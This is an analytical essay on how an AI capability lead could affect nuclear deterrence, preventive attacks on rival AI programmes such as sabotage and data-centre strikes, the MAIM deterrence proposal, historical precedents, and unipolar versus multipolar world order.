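In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues in detail against Fearon's conclusion. He argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't afford to keep up. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The country ahead in AI could then build satellites to find submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, faster than its rival could add weapons.

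His own figures only partly support this. He imagines the price of an interceptor falling a hundredfold, to $100,000, but the tenfold fall he predicts would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even equal prices would be enough only if each missile required a single interceptor. Decoys would raise the number needed, and so would orbital motion, because at any moment most interceptors in low orbit would be too far from the launch site to help.

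The tenfold fall in prices is uncertain. Pimpale looks at two American rocket companies, where research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI eliminated both, 31 to 51 per cent of the cost would remain, so prices would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require AI to remove most of the cost of production, including materials and welding. Pimpale's partial answer is that the price of parts includes a lot of engineering work. For instance, an instrument that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000 even though its components cost a few thousand. He expects even larger savings on defence products, which have higher paperwork and labour costs.

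Pimpale proposes radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes and laser satellites that could find submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Sanchez thinks both would need advances far beyond what is plausible. If he is right about the physics, using cheap hardware to launch more satellites would not reveal the submarines that a few expensive ones miss.

A lead of seven or eight months, like the current American one, is also much too short to build a global network of satellites and interceptors, and rivals would see the launches. Rendall and colleagues mention the objection that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Pimpale's scenario therefore depends on the lead growing. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, the leader might build faster than its rival could respond, and Lalwani accepts that such a sudden change could alter her conclusions.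 In the meantime, the rival would still have netting, decoys and trucks, and might try to sabotage the leader's AI programme.

### Small arsenals, non-nuclear states and coercion

Fearon's argument is stronger for large arsenals than for small ones. Suppose an attacker destroys each missile before launch with a probability of 95 per cent, and intercepts each survivor with a probability of 80 per cent. If every missile carries one warhead, a state with 600 missiles can expect 30 to survive and six to reach their targets. For a state with 50 missiles, the average number reaching their targets is 0.5, and there is about a 60 per cent chance that none will.

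North Korea, Fearon's main example, is therefore one of the less secure cases. A 40 per cent chance of losing at least one city would probably still deter an American government from starting a war merely to remove Kim, but it might not deter one that believed North Korea was about to launch anyway. Seoul is also close enough for North Korea to bombard with conventional missiles, which gives Kim some additional protection.

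The argument does not apply to a state with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory from such a state, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground, exposed to better sensors and weapons. Both sides might also be more reluctant to attack if each feared that the other had secretly broken into its networks. But he concedes that if only one state could find and repair its own flaws while disabling its enemy's communications, it would have a great advantage, at least for a while.

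An AI lead could also matter in disputes in which a nuclear power's survival is not at stake. China could use AI to improve its targeting of American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and an American president might not risk nuclear war in response. Regional AI superiority could therefore be enough to seize territory in some cases, even if no AI lead would let one nuclear power conquer another. States that noticed this would have a stronger motive to get nuclear weapons, and Fearon thinks AGI might make those weapons easier to get.

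Coercion is the hardest case for his argument. He argues that a nuclear state can resist any threat by raising the risk of nuclear war, if the matter is important enough. But suppose an AI leader threatens to disrupt a rival's banks unless the rival drops a trade rule that it values at 1. In the auction described above, the rival would run no more than a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war to keep the rule. Its nuclear weapons would be of little use, and the leader could then make another small demand.

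Nuclear states have fought limited conflicts. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied Indian positions near Kargil and the two armies fought for weeks. So subnuclear dominance could bring real but limited gains. The cyberweapon Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, which would destroy most of a country's infrastructure, would threaten that country's survival and make nuclear retaliation much more credible. Mueller notes that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, but that neither side is likely to know in advance where the threshold is. A state with an AI lead that relied on small acts of coercion could cross it by mistake.

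### Mueller on mistaken beliefs

A government might attack because it believes a disarming strike is possible, even if it isn't. In the Perry World House volume, the editors extend Mueller's point about the importance of leaders' beliefs, and conclude that a belief in new capabilities can be as destabilising as the capabilities themselves.

The leading state could wrongly trust an AI's plan for a first strike, but the weaker state seems more likely to wrongly believe such a plan exists, because it would hear its rival's boasts but not see the failed trials. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that states worried about losing their nuclear weapons would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take ambiguous warnings more seriously. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, adds that states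 less confident in their second strike are more likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

Something similar happened in the early 1980s, when Soviet leaders feared an American surprise attack. In 1981 the KGB began a worldwide search for signs of one. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The United States was not preparing a first strike, but Soviet fears of one had made the error much more dangerous.

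The lack of a realistic test should make an attacker hesitate, but it also makes it hard to reassure the other side. An AI leader can't prove that its systems would fail to find a rival's submarines, and the rival wouldn't believe a promise never to use those systems. The rival can regain confidence in its deterrent by building more submarines and decoys, but that takes years, while it can order its forces to launch on warning almost immediately.

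Mueller does not think such fears must lead to war. Leaders tend not to take large risks knowingly, and China's leaders might be content to let the United States develop AGI first and then make better use of it themselves. Frelinger and Mueller worry more about a race driven by the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Mueller therefore advises a state that leads in AI not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts Washington could do much to lower these expectations, because AI companies have more influence over them and attract investment by raising them.

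## Attacking a rival's AI programme to stop its lead

A government that expects a rival to pull ahead in AI could try to slow it down without starting a general war. It could steal the rival's models, sabotage them, or bomb the data centres where they run. These measures are preventive because they aim to stop the rival from gaining an advantage it does not yet have. They make sense only if the delay is worth the response they provoke.

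### From espionage to air strikes

Espionage carries the least risk of war. A stolen model or training method helps the thief catch up but doesn't slow the victim, who may never notice the loss. Sabotage is meant to slow the victim. Hackers or an insider could corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a model, so that it fails or yields a worse model than its builders expect. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It probably ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. The victim also learns from such an attack which weakness to repair, so the attack may work only once.

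Physical attacks are harder to deny. A strike on a data centre destroys existing compute, while striking or blockading a chip factory prevents future compute from being built. An attack on chip supply would probably also involve a third country, because most chips in American data centres come from Taiwan.

A state that has already won the race might also use any of these measures. A RAND typology of preventive actions, whose abstract appears in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, covers both a government that fears a rival is about to win and one that already has AGI and faces challenges to its new dominance.

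### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask how strongly AGI would push governments towards preventive attacks. They assume rapid progress continues and examine the politics that would follow. RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes its four main variables in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*): the shift in power that leaders expect, how well the available preventive measures would work, the drawbacks of using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

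An expected shift in power creates the most pressure to attack if it is large, fast and lasting. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as Ding's theory predicts, a state that has fallen behind has time to catch up. But if AI systems improve themselves and change the military balance within months, waiting looks much more dangerous.

An attack would be more effective against a rival whose progress depends on a few sites. A programme that needs a handful of enormous data centres is vulnerable, but progress that comes from algorithms is harder to destroy because an algorithm can be copied onto a memory stick. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend that states build dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which would make an attack less useful and more expensive.

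The drawbacks of an attack include lost weapons and diplomatic damage, but between nuclear powers the risk of general war matters far more. The inevitability variable covers both war and the extreme demands a rival might make once it was stronger. Canada does not plan to sabotage its far stronger neighbour's industries, because for most of the past century it has not expected an invasion.

A simple formula shows how the four interact. Suppose an attack works with probability *s* and delays the rival by *D* years. Each year of inferiority would cost the attacker *L* if the rival exploited its lead, which it would do with probability *h*. The attack itself costs *c*, and it sets off a general war with probability *r*, at a cost of *W*. Attacking then pays only if

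s × D × h × L > c + r × W.

If s is 0.6, D is two years, h is 0.5 and L is 10, the expected benefit of attacking is 6. If c is 1, W is 200 and the risk of general war is 2 per cent, the expected harm is 5, so a government that decided purely by comparing the two would attack. At a 3 per cent risk the expected harm is 7, and it would not. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that small changes in a leader's estimate of the risk of escalation could reverse the decision. The delay is also much more valuable if the attacker can use it to gain a permanent lead, which makes belief in a lasting first-mover advantage dangerous.

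Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. They think a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This seems plausible, because a state that already had AGI would know how powerful it was and might be able to use it in the attack. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast, probably against a stronger opponent. But a state with a monopoly may still choose not to attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme during its own four-year nuclear monopoly, even though any later attack would be more dangerous.

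Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because officials who understand how powerful AI could become may prepare for it better but may also be readier to attack. Some evidence of this comes from RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Real officials might be more cautious because they would have to live with the consequences, but they would also have less time to think.

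### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the same pressure could help keep the peace. They argue that if one state tries to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it is finished, because they will fear defeat if it succeeds and a disaster that harms everyone if its builders lose control. The rivals will start with covert attacks on training runs and, if necessary, physically attack data centres. A government that expects this will not try to gain dominance this way. Hendrycks and his colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

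They deny advocating attacks, and compare their analysis to Cold War work on nuclear deterrence, which described a mutual threat without recommending nuclear war. They contrast it with proposals to seize a monopoly through superintelligence. But the paper recommends ways to make the threat more stable, such as agreeing on steps of escalation, being more open about data centres and building them far from cities. So it is partly a policy proposal, and its critics are right to ask whether the policy would work.

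MAIM requires a rival to notice the project in time, to be willing to act, and to succeed. Suppose the chances of these are 80, 80 and 60 per cent. The project then fails with a probability of only

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.384.

A government might well go ahead with an AI project if it had a better than even chance of surviving a rival's threat to attack it. If stopping a project took three independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, only about one project in seven would survive, and the threat would be much more persuasive.

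In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), three RAND researchers doubted that rivals could meet these conditions. Mazarr has since restated the criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and added that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers were fairly safe because neither could disarm the other, so each could wait. Under MAIM, each side must be able to disable the other's programme and has to act before it is too late. Defenders of MAIM could answer that sabotage might kill nobody, which makes the threat more credible. This is a fair point about cyber attacks, but it is weaker for bombing because bombs are more likely to kill people.

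The theory also conflicts with the advice of Burdette and Demelash, who want data centres to be hard to destroy so that nobody tries. MAIM works only if data centres stay vulnerable. A government can't fully follow both, and one that hardened its own sites while its rival's stayed exposed would look as though it were preparing to win.

### Seeing progress and choosing a threshold

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that sabotage can deter states only if AI companies' security is strong enough to keep advanced models away from terrorists and other private groups, yet weak enough for rival states to watch the work and interfere with it. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that level, since defences that stop a skilled criminal gang also hinder a foreign intelligence service.

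How much warning a rival gets depends on how fast the leading programme advances. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that if the last stage of development takes months or years, China would probably have time to notice an American project and respond. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could leave it unprepared, though such a jump would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. China would have more trouble detecting a better algorithm than a new data centre, whose construction shows up in satellite images.

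Even with perfect intelligence on a rival, a state would need to know what to look for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of a red line at training a model with some advanced level of cyber ability. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, so a company could cross such a line before anyone knew, including the company itself. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. This is closer to what rivals fear, but AI already does part of that research, and there may be no particular day when extensive automation becomes full automation.

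Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps over a long period, and in some fields well before others, so he sees no obvious moment to attack. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied to critics that deterrence can work without perfectly sharp lines, and that rivals should watch for the automation of AI research. Cold War deterrence tolerated some vagueness, since the United States never said exactly which Soviet move against West Berlin would lead to nuclear war. But crossing into West Berlin was a visible act that Soviet leaders could avoid by staying where they were, whereas an AI company could gradually cross the threshold just by continuing its normal work.

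Mazarr's view that AI progress is gradual also weakens the case for MAIM. If no single step brings dominance, no single step is worth a war, and governments have less need of MAIM's threat. If he is wrong and progress is very fast, the threat is more useful, but rivals have less time to see the danger and carry out the threat. He thinks neither the American nor the Chinese government currently expects a sudden decisive shift. American officials assume they are ahead and will stay there, and most reports of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which applications matter as much as the best model. A dramatic breakthrough could quickly change those perceptions.

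### How long destroyed compute would delay a rival

A quantitative model from July 2026 estimates what an attack would achieve, which earlier arguments about MAIM had not done. It starts from the effective compute a country would need to reach superintelligence. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so halving the computation needed for a given result counts as much as doubling the number of chips. The model projects how fast American and Chinese compute and algorithms will improve, removes some of one country's compute, and calculates how much later that country reaches the target. It assumes China has about 9 per cent of the world's compute at the time of the attack.

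A single attack that destroys even 90 per cent of a country's compute causes little delay if the country keeps building. Suppose its compute would have tripled every year, from one unit now to three next year and nine the year after. The attack leaves 0.1 units, but the country still adds two units in the first year and six in the second, so it ends up with 8.1 units instead of nine.

| Time after the attack | Compute without an attack | Compute after an attack | How far behind schedule |
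|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1 | 0.1 | About 25 months |
| One year | 3 | 2.1 | About 4 months |
| Two years | 9 | 8.1 | About 5 weeks |

The tripling is only an illustration, but the July model shows the same kind of recovery. An attacker can cause a longer delay by also cutting off new chips, or by destroying new data centres as they open, which would amount to a continuing war. Even so, no scenario in the model delays the victim by more than three years if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. An earlier attack can achieve more, but leaders would then have less evidence that the danger was real.

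The victim can also recover by pooling its remaining chips. In peacetime a country's AI chips belong to competing companies, which use many of them to serve customers. In the model, the government responds to an attack by giving the leading company 90 per cent of both surviving and new compute, to use entirely for AI research. This almost cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip supply. After some lighter attacks, the leading company ends up with more compute than it would have had in peace. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan intended to slow American AI could therefore speed up the most advanced American project.

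Several assumptions shorten the model's estimated delays. The model assumes that the victim keeps racing and that someone keeps paying for data centres, although investors and insurers might refuse to after a bombing. It also assumes that AI speeds up its own research, so that better algorithms quickly make up for missing chips. If that effect is weaker, losing compute would set the victim back for longer. The model measures only the loss of compute. Its author leaves open whether cyber attacks on AI projects or economic sanctions could deter rivals better than bombing.

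A three-year delay is more than four times as long as the present American lead in AI models, so an attack that caused one could put the attacker in front if the victim did not reply in kind, but that condition is hard to meet. The model's author thinks a Chinese attack on American compute would be almost infeasible, because China would have to reach many more sites and its military is less able to fight far from home. China also relies on imported chips, both legal and smuggled, and would damage its own supply by attacking the factories that make them. If the United States then struck back, China would be further behind than before its attack.

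An attack might also make the years it gains more dangerous. A government that has just lost its data centres has strong reasons to move its AI work to secret, fortified sites under military control, and to concentrate on weapons that could prevent another attack. An attacker that wanted to give researchers time to make AI safe would then have turned a commercial project into a wartime one, and an attacker that wanted to avoid domination would have made the likely winner far more hostile.

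### Retaliation and hair triggers

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so isn't credible. In the July model, a multi-year delay requires hitting several dozen targets. That would still be an enormous attack on a nuclear power, and a government could hardly present it as limited. A much smaller attack would be easier to contain but would achieve much less.

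Cyber sabotage avoids part of this difficulty, because the victim may not be sure who did it and nobody has to die. Under MAIM, fear of sabotage is supposed to keep states from pursuing provocative projects, but in Root's simplest game they sabotage each other all the time. This suggests that the most likely future is years of intrusions that each government answers with its own, rather than a quiet balance of threats or a bombing campaign.

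A threat also has to reach the people it is meant to deter. *Against racing to AGI* points out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that someone always won't have heard about it. A company director who didn't know of the threat, or who dismissed it, could continue a project that rivals were ready to attack. Better hardware and algorithms would also make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find, so even a successful system of threats would probably be temporary.

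Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worry most about mistakes. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other's research obsessively for signs of a moment that nobody could define. A false intelligence report, like the one about the Chinese ship in 2026, would be more dangerous if the standing policy were to attack before it was too late. Mazarr would rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead, and Frelinger and Mueller also prefer resilience to threats.

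Mazarr argues, less convincingly, that the threat of attack might encourage a state to sprint to superintelligence, because a state that reached it before its rival attacked could block the attack. But he also expects the benefits of advanced AI to take years to become tangible. If a new superintelligence would need years to change the military balance, the state could not use it to protect its data centres in the first week.

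*Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotage to slow AI development raises the risk of conflict, but so does an unrestrained race. Its greater concern is how MAIM might affect the AI systems themselves. To stay competitive while policing its rivals, each state would want AI that strongly favoured its own side, which could make power-seeking systems more common. A long period of mutual sabotage could therefore increase the danger of losing control of AI, one of the dangers MAIM was supposed to prevent.

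### China in 1964 and Iraq in 1981

No state has yet attacked another's AI programme to stop it from taking the lead, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons programmes. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), used declassified documents to reconstruct how the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme. The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President Kennedy, and in July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

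In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed a study of possible attacks on China's nuclear sites. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the political damage and military risks of preventing it. An attack would probably only delay the bomb, and the United States could not be sure that it had found all the important sites. In September President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

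American intelligence analysts had judged in August that a Chinese test was unlikely before the end of the year. They had also expected China to use plutonium, but the bomb contained enriched uranium, so they had misunderstood how the programme worked. An attack based on their assessment might have missed the programme's most important parts. The conflict that some officials thought inevitable never came. President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, and the two governments were soon cooperating against the Soviet Union.

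Robert Johnson's reasoning covers three of Burdette and Demelash's variables, since he expected a modest shift in power, a short delay and serious consequences. His reasoning would apply only partly to AGI, because he could assume that the United States would keep overwhelming nuclear superiority over China for years. An American official who believed that a Chinese superintelligence could disarm the United States would not make that assumption.

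On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun to operate. Israel lost no planes, and Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not retaliate. The raid was a complete military success, and many people have since cited it as proof that preventive strikes work.

The raid's effect on Iraq's nuclear programme is much less clear. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), drew on Iraqi sources and found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without a firm decision or an organised weapons programme. The raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who worked on it, later said that it grew from 400 people to 7,000. His figures may be unreliable, because other claims he made about Iraqi weapons proved false. But inspectors did find a large hidden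 programme after the Gulf War of 1991, and the war and the inspections ended it.

Supporters of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that it might have had one with a working reactor and a few more years of peace. This is possible, though Osirak was under international inspection and French technicians worked there, so diverting enough plutonium unnoticed would have been hard. The raid seems to have removed one route to a bomb and strengthened Iraq's determination to find another.

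An attack on an AI programme would differ from the attack on Osirak in ways that mostly favour the victim. Iraq could not build another reactor by itself and France did not replace the one it lost, whereas the United States and China both have the engineers and money to rebuild data centres. They could also retaliate, which Iraq could barely do. But the most advanced chips come from very few factories, so AI programmes depend on outside suppliers, much as Iraq depended on France. The July model suggests that this dependence matters more to a country early in its programme than to one that has already installed most of the chips it needs.

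Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied a larger set of cases, from 1941 to 2000, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, when they had previously fought its owner. This supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on expectations of conflict. American and Chinese forces have not fought a war since the Korean War ended in 1953. A bloody clash over Taiwan could make an attack on AI facilities more likely, even if neither side's AI had improved.

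### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres

Data centres have now been attacked, though not to stop a rival's AI lead. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones across the Middle East. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, reports that the retaliatory strikes hit three Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted banks, payment platforms and other customers. A month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, legitimate military targets.

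Vogt and Kollars describe these strikes as a way to punish important American companies and the local organisations that used them, and to threaten further punishment. Iran was not trying to stop the United States from building a better model. The sites provided cloud services to the region, and their loss did not noticeably slow American AI development, most of which takes place in the United States. The strikes are therefore weak evidence on whether an attack can delay the country that leads in AI.

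Iran's strikes on data centres weaken one assumption behind MAIM, that states would attack data centres mainly to stop a dangerous project. Iran was already fighting the United States when it carried them out. Data centres are also attractive targets in an ordinary war because they are large, expensive and immobile, and many organisations may depend on them. If American and Chinese forces fought over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's data centres to hurt its economy or disrupt its military. The victim could easily mistake this for an attempt to cripple its AI programme for good, and respond more violently than the attacker expected.

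### What Stokes proposed

In September 2026, Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS had published on 27 August, started a public dispute over the possibility of bombing China's data centres. The report's summary doesn't mention bombing. It proposes an exercise on possible American intervention and advises Washington to prepare to copy or steal China's AGI if China builds it first.

*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a more explicit passage from the body of the report, in which Stokes wrote that a state that had fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems". He thought cyber attacks for this purpose "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also wrote that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but that this "would cross a major threshold that heretofore has not been crossed"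 in relations with China. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he called bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

The United States leads in AI models, but Stokes was considering the unlikely case that China makes a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics, and comes close to AGI first. He thought the US government should then consider extreme measures, including strikes before China completed its AGI. At an online event on 3 September, he said that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how earlier officials had studied nuclear weapons, working "backwards from the science to the policy implications".

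Some coverage presented this as a proposal to attack. The headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German report, translates as "Crazy proposal: USA should bomb China's AGI data centres". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes Stokes's report as "suggesting military strikes". Stokes had asked the government to consider whether and when such strikes might make sense, and had warned that they could start a war, but he had not recommended carrying them out.

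Not all of the criticism was based on a misreading. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". WinFuture reports that Chinese state media likened attacks on civilian data centres to terrorism. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese-language Canadian site 华侨网, conceded that a think-tank report is not American policy but argued that openly discussing such attacks poisons the atmosphere.

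Stokes and Hartung agree that bombing could start a war between nuclear powers, but they disagree on whether a government should plan an attack anyway. The 1964 study supports planning, because careful analysis helped persuade American leaders not to attack. But that study was secret, whereas Chinese officials could read about Stokes's proposal within days. If they took it seriously, they would have a reason to hide their most advanced AI projects, which would make it harder for American intelligence to tell whether China was close to AGI.

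Stealing China's AGI, as Stokes suggests, would address the danger he describes better than bombing would. If the United States copied the system, it would no longer be behind, and it would have caught up without bombing anyone. But it might not be able to steal the system in time. Stokes himself says that for decades the American government has not organised its intelligence services to steal technological secrets.

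## One global leader or several regional ones

Stokes worried about a single rival overtaking the United States. Competition in AI could leave one state ahead everywhere, or several states each ahead in its own part of the world. Since long before AI, political scientists have disagreed about whether the world is most peaceful with one great power (unipolar), two (bipolar) or several (multipolar). Their theories concern overall military and economic power, so they apply to AI only to the extent that an AI lead brings that kind of power.

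### Wohlforth and Gilpin on a single leader

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance after the Soviet collapse was durable and peaceful, though many scholars had expected it to be brief and prone to conflict. He reasoned that no other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the leader, so none would compete for its place. The leader could also settle quarrels among other states, because everyone would know that the side it joined would win. Weaker states would be better off siding with the leader than resisting it. He thought the main threat to this dominance was the United States losing interest in the rest of the world.

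This argument fits the bargaining model well. When power is very unequal, governments have less room to disagree about who would win, so fewer wars start from private information. But other governments have to be able to see the lead, which is harder with AI. They can count aircraft carriers, but they already disagree about whether China's models are two or eight months behind.

Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, traces a related idea to Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. On this view, a system of states is stable when one unchallenged power leads a clear hierarchy. But states grow at different rates, and when a lesser one catches up, the others gather into two blocs and a small crisis can start a war over who will lead. Technology played a part in Greece, where naval power, better fortifications and money from trade all favoured Athens. Gilpin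 thinks most wars come from distrust and escalation, and he does not claim that a hierarchy prevents them all. He considers uneven growth a necessary but not a sufficient cause of the largest wars.

So Gilpin's theory favours a single leader only while its lead lasts, and the spread of technology tends to shorten that lead. In an earlier book, summarised by E-International Relations, Gilpin explained that technology spreads from established powers to rising ones, which then grow unusually fast. A rising state's prestige lags behind its power. If a state's AI had improved faster than its reputation, the state would expect concessions that other governments saw no reason to make.

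### Monteiro's count of wars

In *Unrest Assured*, Nuno Monteiro accepts that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one, but he points out that it can still fight other states. Between 1990 and 2011, the United States fought in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The first two rows below are his figures. A great-power year is one great power existing for one year. The last row divides his number of wars by the length of each period.

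| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per decade | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The war in Afghanistan accounts for 11 of the 13 years that the United States spent at war, so the 59 per cent is less alarming than it looks. Before 1945 there were about six great powers at a time, so measuring wars per great power makes that period look calmer than it was. Per decade, great powers went to war most often when there were several of them and least often when there were two. Neither measure accounts for the size of a war, and both world wars happened when there were several great powers. Monteiro considers the unipolar period too short for a proper test, and his aim is to explain how a sole great power gets into wars, not to rank the three systems.

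His explanation is that a weak state threatened by the only great power can't turn to another for support, as it could during the Cold War. It also can't be sure that the leader will remain content with things as they are. Some weak states give in, while others arm themselves, possibly with nuclear weapons, and the leader may attack to stop them. If the leader withdraws from a region instead, the larger states there become freer to fight each other. A leader can also stay involved in some regions while withdrawing from others. In the 1990s the United States stayed involved almost everywhere except Africa, from which it largely withdrew after leaving Somalia in 1994.

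The American war on Iran fits this pattern, because the state with the global lead in AI attacked a country without nuclear weapons. But the United States also attacked Iraq in 2003 without modern AI, so the Iran war is not good evidence that an AI lead makes a state more aggressive.

Monteiro's theory would not apply if one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, because he applies it only while other states keep real freedom of action. In his terms, a state that controlled the foreign policy of all the others would be a hegemon. Wars between states might then be rare, but nobody could protect the other states if the hegemon mistreated them.

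### The risk of getting there

Even if a world with one AI leader were peaceful, some state would first have to pull ahead, and its rivals would know what they stood to lose by falling behind. The commitment problem is most severe during this transition. The unipolar world that Wohlforth described came about when the Soviet Union broke up from within, without a war over which state would lead, and China shows no sign of breaking up.

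Suppose, using invented figures, that having a single global leader would cut the chance of a major war from 1 per cent a year to 0.2 per cent, but that the struggle to become that leader would add a 10 per cent chance of war. The lower yearly risk would have to last about 12 and a half years to offset the risk added by the struggle. That period would be shorter if the yearly risk without a single leader were above 1 per cent.

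American dominance did last that long. Christopher Layne recalls that after the Soviet collapse, he and the balance-of-power theorist Kenneth Waltz predicted that unipolarity would soon give way to multipolarity. They were wrong at least about the timing. In 2023, Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks still defended the idea of a unipolar world, while Joshua Shifrinson replied that unipolarity was already "an artifact of the past." But American dominance rested on fleets, bases and a huge economy, which are a much stronger foundation for 12 years of peace than an AI lead of seven or eight months.

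### Waltz and Mearsheimer on several leaders

Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that unchecked power endangers everyone else, so states arm themselves and form alliances to balance the strongest. By this reasoning, several AI leaders would be safer than one, because none could dominate the others. *Foreign Affairs* reports that middle powers hope AI will lead to a multipolar world.

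Waltz is awkward to cite in favor of several regional leaders, because he thought two great powers were safer than several. With several, a minor ally can drag a great power into a war it does not want, as Serbia's quarrel with Austria-Hungary did in 1914. He also later said he had been wrong to conflate a system's durability with its peacefulness. A balance of power may keep any one state from ruling the world without preventing wars, which states sometimes fight to restore the balance.

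The number of possible wars also grows quickly with the number of leaders. Two leaders form one pair, but five form ten. If each pair had a 1 per cent chance of war in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one war would be almost 10 per cent. The risk would be lower for distant pairs such as Brazil and India, which have little to fight about, and balancing might lower it for the other pairs.

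John Mearsheimer explains why there might be several leaders. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest, he argues that no state can dominate the whole world, because sending and supplying armies across oceans is very hard and nationalism makes hostile countries hard to rule. He thinks a great power can at most dominate its own region, and that only the United States has done so in modern times.

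In Mearsheimer's theory, each regional leader tries to stop others from emerging, because a state with no serious enemies nearby is free to interfere elsewhere. The United States helped defeat imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and Japan, and then worked to contain the Soviet Union. Mearsheimer and Byun (2026) argue that the United States now has a vital interest in preventing China from dominating East Asia. If they are right, a state that won regional AI superiority could expect a distant great power to start arming its neighbours.

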